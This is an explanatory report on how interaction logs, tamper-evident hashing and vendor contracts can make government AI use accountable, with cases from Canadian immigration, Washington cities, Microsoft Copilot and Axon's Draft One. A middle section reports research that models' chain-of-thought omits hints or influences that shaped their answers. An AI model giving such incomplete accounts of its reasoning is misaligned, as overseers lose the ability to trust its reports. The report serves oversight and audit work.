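# Interaction Logs and Accountability for Government Use of AI

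## What an interaction log is and what accountability requires

An interaction log is any stored record of a person's use of an AI system. In government, that person is typically an official using a chatbot or an assistant built into office software. The log may contain what the official typed or uploaded (the prompt) and what the system returned (the output), or it may record only who used the system, when, and for what action. Journalists and legislators have begun asking agencies for these logs because a letter that a chatbot drafted looks like any other letter once an official has signed it.

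An immigration officer deciding a long application for permanent residence might give the file to a chatbot and ask for a summary, read the summary, ask for a draft refusal, change a few sentences and send the letter. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memo to US agencies, lists summarizing documents and preparing first drafts among the common federal uses of AI.

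In a similar case in February 2026, Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a biomedical researcher at McMaster University, because her job duties did not match the work experience she claimed. The duties listed in the refusal letter included wiring control circuits and building robot panels, work Adé had never done or claimed to have done (Powell, 2026, *When AI gets it wrong*). In a notice in the letter, the department disclosed that it had used generative AI in reviewing the application and said that an officer had verified the generated content. It later said that a human officer made the decision and that generative AI played no role in it (Peoples Gazette, 2026, *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application*, relaying the Toronto Star's reporting). "I would love to see what the officer saw," said Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic. The department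 reopened the file after Vukelic asked for reconsideration.

The letter could have come about in several ways. A model may have made up the duties, the software may have opened another applicant's file, or an officer may have copied a paragraph from an earlier letter while the AI did something unrelated. Each calls for a different fix, and Adé could not tell from the letter which had happened. Stated policy does not help much either. *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, an earlier briefing note from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, ruled out using generative AI tools such as ChatGPT to support decisions on applications.

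### Where the traces lie

The officer in the ordinary case leaves traces in up to five places, and different people control them.

The nearest trace is the officer's own chat history. By default, OpenAI keeps ChatGPT conversations in the user's account until the user deletes them, though an organization on its Enterprise plan can set a limit of 90 days or more. This trace depends heavily on the habits of the person whose conduct is in question. When two public media outlets in Washington state requested two years of ChatGPT logs from city governments, they got thousands of pages from staff and nothing from the mayor of Bellingham, Kim Lund. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) reports that Lund had used ChatGPT and Claude for city work without logging in, and so had no saved chats. Some of the staff logs end with the employee asking the chatbot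 how to export a chat history, which suggests that the cities were relying on individuals to produce their own logs.

A second copy may sit in a store that the agency administers and the officer never sees. For example, Microsoft copies prompts and responses from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and Teams, into a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, which compliance staff can search with software for finding evidence. Suppose the agency keeps these messages for 30 days and then deletes them. The officer writes a prompt on day 1 and deletes the chat on day 10. The chat vanishes from the screen, but the copy moves to another hidden folder and stays searchable until day 30. A cleanup job then erases it, usually within about a week. Microsoft warns customers that the messages visible in the app are therefore a poor guide to what the agency still has.

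Some agencies store much more than the conversation. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs a chat platform called USAi for federal agencies. According to a privacy assessment from the FHFA, the federal housing finance regulator, USAi collects prompts and responses, the content of uploaded documents, users' ratings, IP addresses, times of access and what users click.

The company that supplies the AI may have a third copy. When a user of the consumer versions of ChatGPT deletes a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless the company must keep it for legal or security reasons. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives the same period for files that a user removes from a project. The Department of the Treasury's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026) suggests that the Treasury is an enterprise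 customer. OpenAI also offers enterprise customers a service that supplies logs for compliance. It keeps the data there for 30 days and advises customers who want it for longer to download it continuously. An agency that never set up the download and learns of a bad refusal three months later will find no record there. With USAi, by contrast, GSA hosts the models itself, and their makers have no access to prompts, responses or uploads.

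Security monitoring leaves a fourth trace, which exists for another purpose and often survives when the others do not. In summer 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, acting head of the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The uploads set off internal alerts and a departmental review, according to officials cited in TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. The agency disputed part of the timeline. According to IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*, its spokesperson said he last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception. The dispute could be settled from a record of dates and times, without anyone reading the conversations.

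The last record is the document that the applicant receives. Since May 2026, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada has included a note by the deciding officer with most refusals of permanent residence, according to its *Explaining application refusals* (2025). The note contains the officer's reasons, though the department may remove sensitive portions. The department does not mention prompts or outputs as part of the note.

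A Canadian Federal Court ruling of November 2026 shows how little one can infer from a final document about how it was written, even when it contains an obvious error. A refugee tribunal had stripped a man of his refugee status, quoting a Federal Court decision that does not exist. Chatbots are known to invent case law, but *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that the judge found it "completely unclear" where the quotation came from and that nobody in the case had raised the use of AI. The man's lawyer attributed the error to carelessness, and the tribunal's parent body says it directs members not to use AI in their decisions. A log from the tribunal's systems might have confirmed AI use. An empty log would have been weaker evidence that no AI was used, since a member could have used a private account.

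### Content logs and activity logs

What an outsider can learn from these traces depends mostly on whether they include the text of prompts and outputs. A content log is the part of an interaction log that holds that text. An activity log is the part that records only who used the system, when, and for which action.

Commercial products store the record of an interaction separately from its text. Microsoft automatically generates an activity log of Copilot use for customers who have auditing switched on. Each entry identifies the user, the time, the application (such as Word), the files Copilot opened to produce its answer, and, where available, the model's name and version. It also lists each message by an identifying number and marks it as a prompt or response, but doesn't include the wording. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026),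 a post on Microsoft's security blog, explains that finding the wording requires a search of the mailbox. An agency can therefore truthfully say that it logs every AI interaction and still be unable to produce the text of any of them.

For the officer's refusal letter, the difference looks like this:

| Question | Activity log | Content log | Refusal letter alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the officer use AI on this file? | Usually, with the time | Yes | Only if the agency discloses it |
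| Did the system open the right applicant's file? | Often, from the file name | Sometimes, from details in the output | No |
| Did the officer ask for a refusal, or ask whether to refuse? | No | Yes | No |
| Where did the false job duties first appear? | No | Yes, if they passed through the chat | No |
| Which sentences did the AI draft? | No | Yes, by comparison with the letter | No |
| Did the officer check the output? | Hints, from timing | Hints, from follow-up prompts | No |
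| Would the officer have refused anyway? | No | Rarely | No |

If the activity log lists a stranger's file among those the assistant opened, that entry explains most of what happened. The log doesn't help if the officer pasted text into the chat, because there is then no file to list.

The wording of a prompt is important evidence of how much an official relied on the AI to decide a case, because different prompts can lead to the same letter. "Draft a refusal on these grounds" suggests that the official had already decided and wanted help with the writing, while "does this applicant qualify?" suggests that the official had handed over some of the judging.

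Comparing a content log with the finished document shows how much of the AI's text remains. The amount varied widely in the Washington records. Sanford found that about half the sentences in a letter from Bellingham's mayor supporting a tribal nation's grant application matched ChatGPT's output in whole or in part. A letter from Everett's mayor to a member of Congress came entirely from the chatbot, while a speech by the same mayor only vaguely resembled its ChatGPT draft.

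Content logs sometimes capture human checking too. ChatGPT told an Everett employee that public comments on a city plan showed significant concern about the pace of development. The employee had read the 29 comments, found them broadly in favor of more housing, and told ChatGPT so. But much checking happens off the screen. An officer who checks a draft letter against the paper file and finds it correct leaves the same log as one who never checks, except perhaps for a longer delay before the letter goes out.

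### What accountability adds to information

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gave public administration a testable definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an agency, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which accountability can mean almost any kind of good government.

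Bovens divides account-giving into three stages. First, the actor informs the forum about what it did, often with explanations. Then the forum questions the actor, and may doubt the information or the legitimacy of the conduct. Finally, the forum judges the conduct. Consequences need not follow every time, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. They can be formal, like a fine or discipline, or informal, like bad publicity. Someone other than the forum can also impose them. Ombudsmen and auditors, for example, usually cannot enforce their findings and rely on a parliament to put pressure on the minister.

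An interaction log supplies information, which is only part of the first stage of accountability. The officer still has to explain why a summary with the wrong job in it seemed good enough. Bovens states that transparency is not sufficient for accountability, since it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. By that standard, a complete log creates no accountability to the applicant if only the agency's IT staff can open it.

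A log is not always necessary, either. The judge in the phantom-citation case never learned where the quotation came from, but sent the decision back to the tribunal because the error undermined it whatever its source. However, the court could not tell whether the same source had put errors into other people's decisions. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom accountability includes "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". Logs of AI use help establish the facts and, to some extent, the causes.

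Four kinds of outsiders use interaction logs. Requesters are members of the public, often journalists, who demand records under freedom of information laws. They can publish what they obtain but have no power to impose penalties. Courts can order an agency to produce evidence and can set aside its decisions. Investigators, such as inspectors general and legislative committees, examine particular incidents. After the ChatGPT uploads at the cybersecurity agency, Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala eight requests, including one for a copy and list of every document uploaded and one for an explanation if nobody had contacted OpenAI about removing them. Auditors examine many interactions at once to look for patterns that no single applicant could see.

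The agency has its own uses for the same material. Its security staff look for leaks, and its managers look for misconduct. In one scenario in the National Archives memo, a security department suspects an employee of using resources inappropriately, pulls that person's AI activity for a set period and bases an investigation on it. Using the log this way also makes it an official record, under a legal test discussed later. The agency's lawyers may want proof that a human made the decision, as the Canadian department claimed in Adé's case. A log could support or refute that claim. The agency decides when to look in all of these uses, and critics dispute whether logging then protects anyone else.

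### How much official AI use there is

Governments publish counts of AI systems far more readily than counts of conversations with them. In April 2026 the White House budget office released its inventory for 2025, which listed 3,611 AI use cases at 56 federal agencies, more than double the 1,757 listed a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

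The growth rate is uncertain. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found about the same total for 2025 but growth of only 69%, across 41 agencies, which implies a 2024 baseline of roughly 2,100. Agencies report their own figures, and some of the rise comes from clearer instructions. Some also comes from NASA, which increased its reported use cases from about 18 to 425, according to FedScoop.

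These counts also leave out most of what the officer in the ordinary case was doing. A use case can be a fraud-detection system or a general license for a chatbot. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) reports "generating first drafts" with Copilot in a single line, with a yes and a range of 1 to 100 users. The entry would be the same whether staff generated ten drafts a year or ten thousand. Activity data provide better numbers. When GSA introduced an internal chatbot, it found that 3,959 employees, about 35% of its staff, used it in the first five weeks, and that a typical user entered six prompts in total.

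Agencies must report more about "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome. Brookings counted 445 of them in 2025. More than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risks. Agencies had also moved 32 uses out of the stricter category since 2024. In more than half of these cases, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. An agency that sees the officer's summary and draft as help with paperwork could leave them out of the category for the same reason.

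## Choosing what to record and showing that it is complete

An agency has to decide what to log before anything goes wrong, because nobody can add a missing detail once a complaint arrives. Some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, require logging for high-risk systems but leave most of the details to the agency. One way to settle them is to list the questions an investigator would ask about a bad decision and find the piece of data, or field, that answers each one. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI*, expect regulators, auditors and courts to ask which system and version an organization used, what information went in, what came out, what controls applied, who reviewed the output and what happened next.

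### From questions to fields

Suppose the immigration officer's refusal letter lists jobs that the applicant never held. An investigator would want these fields:

| Question | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked, and when? | User account and time | The officer's login, 10:42 on March 3 |
| What did the officer ask for? | Prompt, with any uploads | "Draft a refusal on these grounds", plus pasted notes |
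| What else did the model see? | Hidden instructions, earlier messages, retrieved documents | The agency's standing instructions, the earlier summary, an employer's letter |
| What did the system do besides write? | Tool calls and their results | A search of the case database and the file it opened |
| Which model answered, with which settings? | Exact model version and settings | The version's full name and date, and how much randomness the software allowed |
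| What came back? | Output | The full draft, and any drafts the officer rejected |
| What did the officer change? | Edited text | The letter as sent |
| What did the agency decide, and about whom? | Case number and decision | Refusal, with the application number |

Officials rarely see everything that the model receives. The software usually inserts hidden instructions before the officer's prompt, written by the agency or vendor and applied to every user. An instruction to look for grounds for refusal could bias thousands of summaries without appearing in any officer's chat history. The agency can store each version of these instructions once and identify it by number in each log entry.

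Many assistants also search the agency's files and add passages from them to the prompt. Recording the file name isn't enough, because someone may edit the file later, so the entry should hold the passages themselves or point to a fixed version. The record should also include earlier messages in the same chat. If an officer works through five applications in one conversation, job duties from the first four can end up in the fifth letter.

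An applicant like Kémy Adé knows her application number but not which official used which tool on what day. General-purpose chatbots have no field for a case number, so the agency would have to search the text of the logs for her name. This would make it hardest to check officers who leave names out of their prompts, as privacy rules often require.

The US Army comes close to requiring a log of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), a memo from the Army's chief information officer, requires the owners of AI systems to capture "input, output, iteration, interaction, feedback, and adaptation". Recording iterations is useful because an officer could otherwise ask the same question four times and keep only the answer that supports a refusal. In principle, the memo covers all aspects of an interaction, but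 it doesn't name hidden instructions, retrieved documents or the model version, so a system owner could easily leave them out.

Logs need to record more when the AI system is an agent, which carries out a task in many steps and chooses each step based on the last. If the immigration department had an agent prepare a refusal, the agent might open the application, look up the standard duties of the occupation, search the web for the employer, compare the two, draft the letter and save it to the case file. The officer would see only the request and the letter. If the agent had opened the wrong file at the start, every later step would be about the wrong person, and a log with only the first prompt and the last output would not show where the error occurred.

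The log needs an entry for each action the agent takes, with the step number, the tool, what the agent sent to the tool, what the tool returned, and whether a person approved the action. It should also record whose permissions the agent used. An agent often works through the account of the officer who started it, so the agency's other systems may list that officer as having opened files the officer never looked at.

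None of this takes much storage. Take an agency with 10,000 staff, each of whom has 20 exchanges with AI on each of 250 working days, and allow 6 kilobytes per exchange, which is about a thousand words:

10,000 × 20 × 250 = 50 million exchanges a year

50 million × 6 KB = 300 GB a year

That fits on an ordinary laptop's drive, and the estimate assumes far heavier use than GSA saw with its internal chatbot. But if one exchange in ten includes a 1 MB attachment, the log grows by another 5,000 GB, so it makes sense to store a pointer to any document that the agency already keeps in a fixed version elsewhere. An agent's task with 50 steps of 6 KB each takes up 300 KB, as much as 50 ordinary exchanges. Most of the cost of a content log comes from protecting the text and reviewing it before release.

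### Why rerunning the prompt is no substitute

Running the same prompt again often produces a different text, so an agency that keeps only the prompts may not be able to reproduce the original output if somebody complains.

The main reason is random sampling. A language model writes in pieces called tokens, each about as long as a short word. At every step it calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If a letter has 300 tokens and each step has a 99% chance of drawing the same token as last time, the chance of getting the same letter is 0.99^300, or about 5%. One different word near the beginning can also change the rest of the letter, because the model calculates each new token from all the text before it.

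A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each token. Even at temperature zero, where it always takes the most likely token, differences in how the servers do arithmetic can change the output. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits. In the standard arithmetic that most programs use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. An agency has no control over who else is using the server. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference that small can change which one the software picks.

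The model may also have changed in the meantime. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks AI companies' documents, OpenAI's GPT-5 sends each request to one of several underlying models, and users may not see which one answered. A log entry that reads only "GPT-5" would therefore not show which model to rerun. Providers also retire models. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that on September 30, 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. If an officer had used that version for a refusal in October, and the applicant found a lawyer in December, the lawyer would be too late to ask for a rerun through Anthropic.

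Reruns are still useful for measuring how often a system fails. An investigator who has the recorded prompt, instructions and documents can run them through the same model 100 times. If 40 of the drafts contain false job duties, the setup is faulty and has probably harmed other applicants too. If none do, the officer or the file becomes a more likely source of the error, but the system could still be at fault, because 100 runs would miss a fault that affects one letter in a thousand about 90% of the time. The investigator needs the stored output to know what the system returned on the day.

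### The model's own account of its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a log, this text looks like an officer's notes on a file, and an agency could easily present it as the reasons for a decision. But researchers have found that it often leaves out what influenced the answer.

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reviews several experiments of this kind. In one, researchers reordered the options in multiple-choice questions. Models changed their answers in up to 36% of cases, but their reasoning never mentioned the order and justified whichever answer they had picked. In others, models made a mistake in a written step and still arrived at the right result, so the written steps cannot have been the whole calculation.

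In a more direct test in 2025, Anthropic researchers added a hint about the answer to the question and looked at the cases in which the model followed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news summary of the work, points out that these prompts were simpler than many real ones. A model given the answer doesn't need to reason and can just repeat the hint.

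Newer models often ignore such hints, which leaves fewer cases to study. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post from 2026, found that the Claude models and twenty others were consistently more likely to disclose that they had followed a hint when the hint was wrong, though there were often few cases with correct hints. If the pattern holds in government offices, an undisclosed influence is most likely where the answer looks fine and nobody has a reason to check it.

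Richards et al. found something similar in 2026. When they inserted a key fact into the input, a model's answer changed from wrong to right, but its written reasoning appeared unchanged and did not acknowledge the fact. Similarly, a colleague's note in an immigration file that the applicant seems untruthful could tip a summary toward refusal while the written reasoning covers only job duties.

Some researchers think that this evidence understates how informative written reasoning is. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* treats the text as a scratchpad that a model can use for tasks that need planning or a memory of earlier steps. On that view, the text can be informative even if it omits some of the model's reasoning. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a model's explanation helps an observer predict how the same model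 will answer related questions.

Their approach suggests how an investigator could use the reasoning in a log. If the reasoning attributes a refusal to part-time work, the investigator can change the file to full-time work, run the model on it several times and see whether the answer changes. The reasoning is therefore worth keeping as a source of hypotheses, although it is poor evidence by itself. With many current models, the agency cannot get the original reasoning. The GPT and Gemini models in the 2026 hint tests, and the newer Claude models, provided only a summary.

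### Where exchanges escape the log

All of these fields can be recorded only if the exchange passes through a system that logs it. The easiest way for staff to avoid such a system is to use a chatbot through a personal account, or without an account, as Bellingham's mayor did. Security alerts like those that Madhu Gottumukkala's uploads triggered cover only the devices and networks that an agency monitors. An agency can block public chatbots on its own network and give staff an official tool good enough that they keep using it, but neither measure prevents them from using a public chatbot on a private phone.

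Even when staff use the official tool, copying and pasting hides which file a prompt drew on and leaves no sign in the finished letter that an AI wrote the pasted text. An agency can restore the link between chat and letter by building the assistant into its case system, so that the software saves the output, the final letter and the case number together. This requires a product that keeps the text, and some vendors discard it by design, as Axon did with the first drafts from Draft One, its tool for writing police reports.

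In 2025, if a user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it, the activity log didn't show that Copilot had opened the file. Zack Korman, who works for the security company Pistachio, found the flaw on July 4 and described it in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. The omission could happen with any file, and users could cause it by accident. Korman himself was trying to trigger log entries to test a product when he noticed that they were unreliable.

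Korman reported the problem, and Microsoft classified it as "important" and scheduled a full fix for August 17. On August 14 Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. It also declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier that lets organizations look up a vulnerability, because customers had no update to install. According to Korman, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same flaw a year earlier. heise online's *Microsoft's Copilot falsified access logs for months* (2025) also reported that Microsoft had known about the flaw for months.

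The fix seems to work. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes asking Copilot to summarize a document without linking to it or citing it, and this time the log listed the files that Copilot had reviewed. That test doesn't show whether older entries are complete. Korman thinks that any organization that used Copilot before August 18, 2025 may well have an incomplete log, but couldn't say how many entries the flaw had affected. If an entry from that period lists no file, an investigator can't conclude that Copilot opened none.

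The same test showed that the copy Microsoft stores in the hidden mailbox folder now lists the files Copilot consulted, along with the exchange itself. Part of the text is in Base64, which anyone can decode because it is an encoding, not encryption. Customers can also retrieve exchanges through a programming interface. An investigator can check one record against another. If the mailbox holds a detailed summary of a document but the activity log shows no file for that minute, the log is probably wrong.

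Microsoft has a good reason to separate text from activity data. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues that putting prompts in the general audit log would expose them to administrators and to any attacker who took over an administrator's account. An agency can keep the two apart and still link them with a shared identifying number.

*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes a second Microsoft gap, which concerned the people who configure AI tools. From at least August 29 to September 25, 2025, Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, failed to log certain administrative actions, including some that affected sharing, publication and logging itself. An administrator could apparently have changed an agent's logging settings in those weeks without leaving a trace of the change. A complete log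 therefore has to cover changes to settings, hidden instructions and permissions, as well as conversations.

Finally, the vendor may hold the log. Ramsden and Loring advise organizations to secure contractual rights to access, export, preserve and delete AI logs, including after the contract ends and during a dispute. They also recommend testing whether a hold on deletion works.

### Log access in US federal contracts

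For US agencies, the most specific rules on vendors' logs are in GSA contract clause GSAR 552.239-7001. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) traces the clause to M-25-22, a memo in which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directed agencies to put certain terms into their AI contracts. GSA announced the final version on September 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 19, according to the law firm Covington's blog, *Inside Government Contracts*.

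Older contracts may not contain GSA's AI clause. GSA issued it as a deviation from its own regulations, ahead of formal rulemaking, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers can decide whether to add it to existing contracts. The clause covers chatbots, agents and AI-enabled document tools, and it overrides conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. An assistant inside Word that a federal official uses to draft letters would normally be covered if the agency bought it under a contract with the clause.

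Paragraph (f) covers systems that take several steps. According to Zava, the contractor must provide a summary of the system's recorded intermediate actions, its routing between models, the sources it retrieved and human reviewers' access. The government must be able to get this summary and an audit trail of administrative actions through a documented programming interface. GSA adds that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", which is consistent with research on chains of thought.

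GSA's first draft, from March 2026, required more, including summaries of intermediate reasoning steps, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). Contractors often resell other companies' models, and their trade association, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, objected in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that they cannot compel model providers to disclose such steps. The final duty applies only to the extent that the system performs and records these functions. This is a large exception, because a vendor whose product records little has little to hand over. If a required capability does not exist when the agency awards the contract, the vendor may develop it on a best-effort basis and offer an interim substitute. Zava recommends retrieving one of these summaries during a trial period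 and checking what is missing.

The drafts also changed on whether logs count as the government's data. In March, GSA listed metadata and logs among the "data outputs" that belong to the government. The law firm Alston & Bird reported that commenters wanted both excluded. The final definition leaves out "technical system-level generated information", but GSA also added a category called government usage context. It covers records that exist because the government used the AI and that either reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. A list of the fifty applicants whose files an officer queried in one morning would seem to qualify, while a server's processing times probably would not. Many activity logs fall between these, so agencies would do well to name in the contract the fields they want.

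When a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data, including copies and backups, and document the deletion, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This protects privacy, but an agency that relies on the vendor's copy of its prompts and outputs will lose them unless it exports them first or orders the vendor in writing to keep them.

The rules on model changes help agencies rerun prompts. Contractors must report material changes that degrade a model's performance or truthfulness, or weaken its safeguards, within seven days of identifying them. They must also make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both the old and new models for at least 30 days before replacing a major version, or 15 days before replacing a minor one. An agency with open complaints could use that time to rerun the disputed prompts on the old model. If another company controls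 the retirement date, however, the contractor must pass on the retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor model.

All of these rights belong to the government as the customer, so an applicant or journalist cannot use them directly and still has to ask the agency.

### Making later changes visible

The agency under suspicion usually controls the log, so outsiders need a way to tell whether anyone has altered it. Some entries in police license-plate search logs, for example, have changed between one download and the next. Agencies can make such changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash however long the text is. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Finding another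 text with the same hash should be practically impossible.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i-1), record i)

Here H is the hash function and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Three entries from the officer's morning might look like this, with made-up four-character hashes in place of real ones:

| Entry | Record | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:31, officer asks for a summary of the application | h(1) = H(h(0), record 1) = 4f1c |
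| 2 | 10:32, system returns a summary with the wrong job duties | h(2) = H(h(1), record 2) = a83e |
| 3 | 10:42, officer asks for a draft refusal | h(3) = H(h(2), record 3) = 19d7 |

Suppose someone at the agency later rewrites record 2 so that the summary contains the correct duties. The hash of that entry is now 5b02, which doesn't match the a83e in the log. If the forger replaces a83e with 5b02, entry 3 stops matching, because its hash depended on a83e. The forger then has to recompute entry 3 and every entry after it.

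A computer can do that quickly, so a chain that never leaves the agency proves little. To make tampering detectable, the agency has to give the latest hash to someone outside, for example by sending it to an inspector general every evening. If the inspector holds 19d7 and the agency later produces a log whose third entry ends in e640, someone has changed at least one of the three records since that evening. The inspector can also detect that somebody has cut the log short, because it will no longer contain the hash from that day. The hash reveals almost nothing about the conversations, so the agency can hand it over without a privacy review.

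A chain is awkward for checking a single exchange. To connect entry 2 with the hash that the inspector holds, a verifier needs every record that comes after it, and most of these concern other people. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented, solves this problem. The agency hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then pairs up those results, and continues until one hash remains, called the root. For four records:

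a = H(record 1), b = H(record 2), c = H(record 3), d = H(record 4)

left = H(a, b), right = H(c, d)

root = H(left, right)

The agency publishes the root. To prove later that record 3 was in the log, it hands over the record and two hashes, d and left. The verifier hashes the record to get c, combines c with d to get right, combines left with right, and compares the result with the published root.

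Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes. The agency with 50 million exchanges a year would need 26 for a year's log. It could give an applicant's lawyer the exchanges from the client's case, with a short proof for each, without disclosing any other applicant's records. The lawyer could then check the exchanges against the root that the agency published on the day of the refusal.

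An agency eventually has to erase much of this text, but removing a record breaks the chain. The agency can solve this by storing the text outside the chain. For each exchange, it generates a random number, called a salt, and computes H(salt, text). The record contains only this salted hash, the time and the entry number. The agency keeps the text and the salt in a separate store and deletes both when the retention period ends. The chain can still be verified, and the log still shows that an exchange took place at, say, 10:32. If the agency deleted the text too early, outsiders can see that it is missing and ask why.

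The salt prevents guessing. Prompts are often short and predictable, so without a salt, an employee could hash "Does applicant 48213 qualify?" for every possible application number and look for a match, even after the deletion. With a long random salt, the employee would have to guess the salt too. But deleting the salt means that if the officer's own printout of the conversation turns up years later, nobody can use the hash to show that it is genuine unless a copy of the salt survived with the printout.

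### Looking for missing exchanges

Hash chains and Merkle trees protect only what enters the log. If an officer asks a chatbot about an applicant on a private phone, the agency's system creates no record, and a check by either method will still show that the log is intact. During the Copilot flaw, a hash chain would have protected defective and correct entries alike from later changes.

An agency needs a second count from a different source to find exchanges missing from its log. Vendors that charge by use count requests for their bills. If the March bill covers 4.2 million requests and the log contains 4 million entries, someone has to account for the other 200,000. The agency can also route all requests through its own server and number each one before it reaches the model, so a lost entry leaves a gap in the numbers. Records of web traffic on the agency's network show visits to public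 chatbots, though not necessarily what anyone typed.

Korman found the Copilot flaw by generating activity and looking for it in the log, and auditors can do the same on purpose. Staff send prompts with known contents, and the auditors check that every field appears in the log. If 1% of exchanges go missing at random, 300 test prompts have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Real gaps are often less random. The Copilot flaw depended on how the user phrased the request, so the tests should include odd requests, long conversations, attachments and every application that includes the assistant.

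These checks cannot cover private phones, but an agency can require officers to state in each case file whether they used AI and, if so, which tool. If a statement turned out to be false, the exchange would still be missing, but a court or disciplinary board could act on the false statement.

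## Keeping the AI's draft of a police report

Draft One writes police reports from body camera audio. Its maker, Axon, is the largest supplier of body cameras to US police. Officers who use Draft One already sign a statement that they used AI, but until about December 2025 the software kept no copy of the AI's draft, so nobody could compare it with the officer's signed report. Public defenders wrote, in an argument that the California Legislature reprinted in a bill analysis, that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on police reports and do no investigation of their own.

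### What the officer does and signs

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes these steps:

1. The officer stops recording. The camera uploads the audio and Axon's software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can start a draft.
2. The officer picks one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length, such as 300 to 500 words.
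3. The officer can type or dictate extra details for the AI to work into the draft.
4. The AI writes the draft. The officer can ask for a shorter or longer version, add more details, discard the draft, or insert it into the report editor.
5. The officer edits the text. Where the audio lacked something, the draft has a placeholder marked INSERT, which the officer must deal with before submitting.
6. The officer types their name under an acknowledgment, then submits the report or copies the text into the department's own records system.

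The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that investigated Draft One in 2025, reported that the AI is a variant of ChatGPT and works from dialogue alone, without the video. It therefore misses anything nobody said aloud, such as the smell of alcohol on a driver's breath, and it can include sounds unrelated to the incident. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) reports that in Heber City, Utah, a camera picked up *The Princess and the Frog* from a television, and the draft said the officer had turned into a frog. Any officer would catch that error, but would be much less likely to notice if the draft said a suspect reached into his waistband when he only reached toward it.

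Departments can turn on two checks meant to ensure that officers read their drafts. One inserts absurd sentences, including one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer deletes them. The other requires the officer to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10% and 40%. Neither shows that the officer checked the facts. Axon counts moved words as changed, so an officer with a 400-word draft could apparently meet a 10% threshold by moving one 40-word sentence. EFF also found that a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards on at least three occasions.

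In the standard acknowledgment, the officer confirms that they reviewed the report in detail and made any necessary edits, says they believe it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events", and agrees to testify to its accuracy if needed. By signing, the officer becomes answerable for every sentence, including those the AI wrote.

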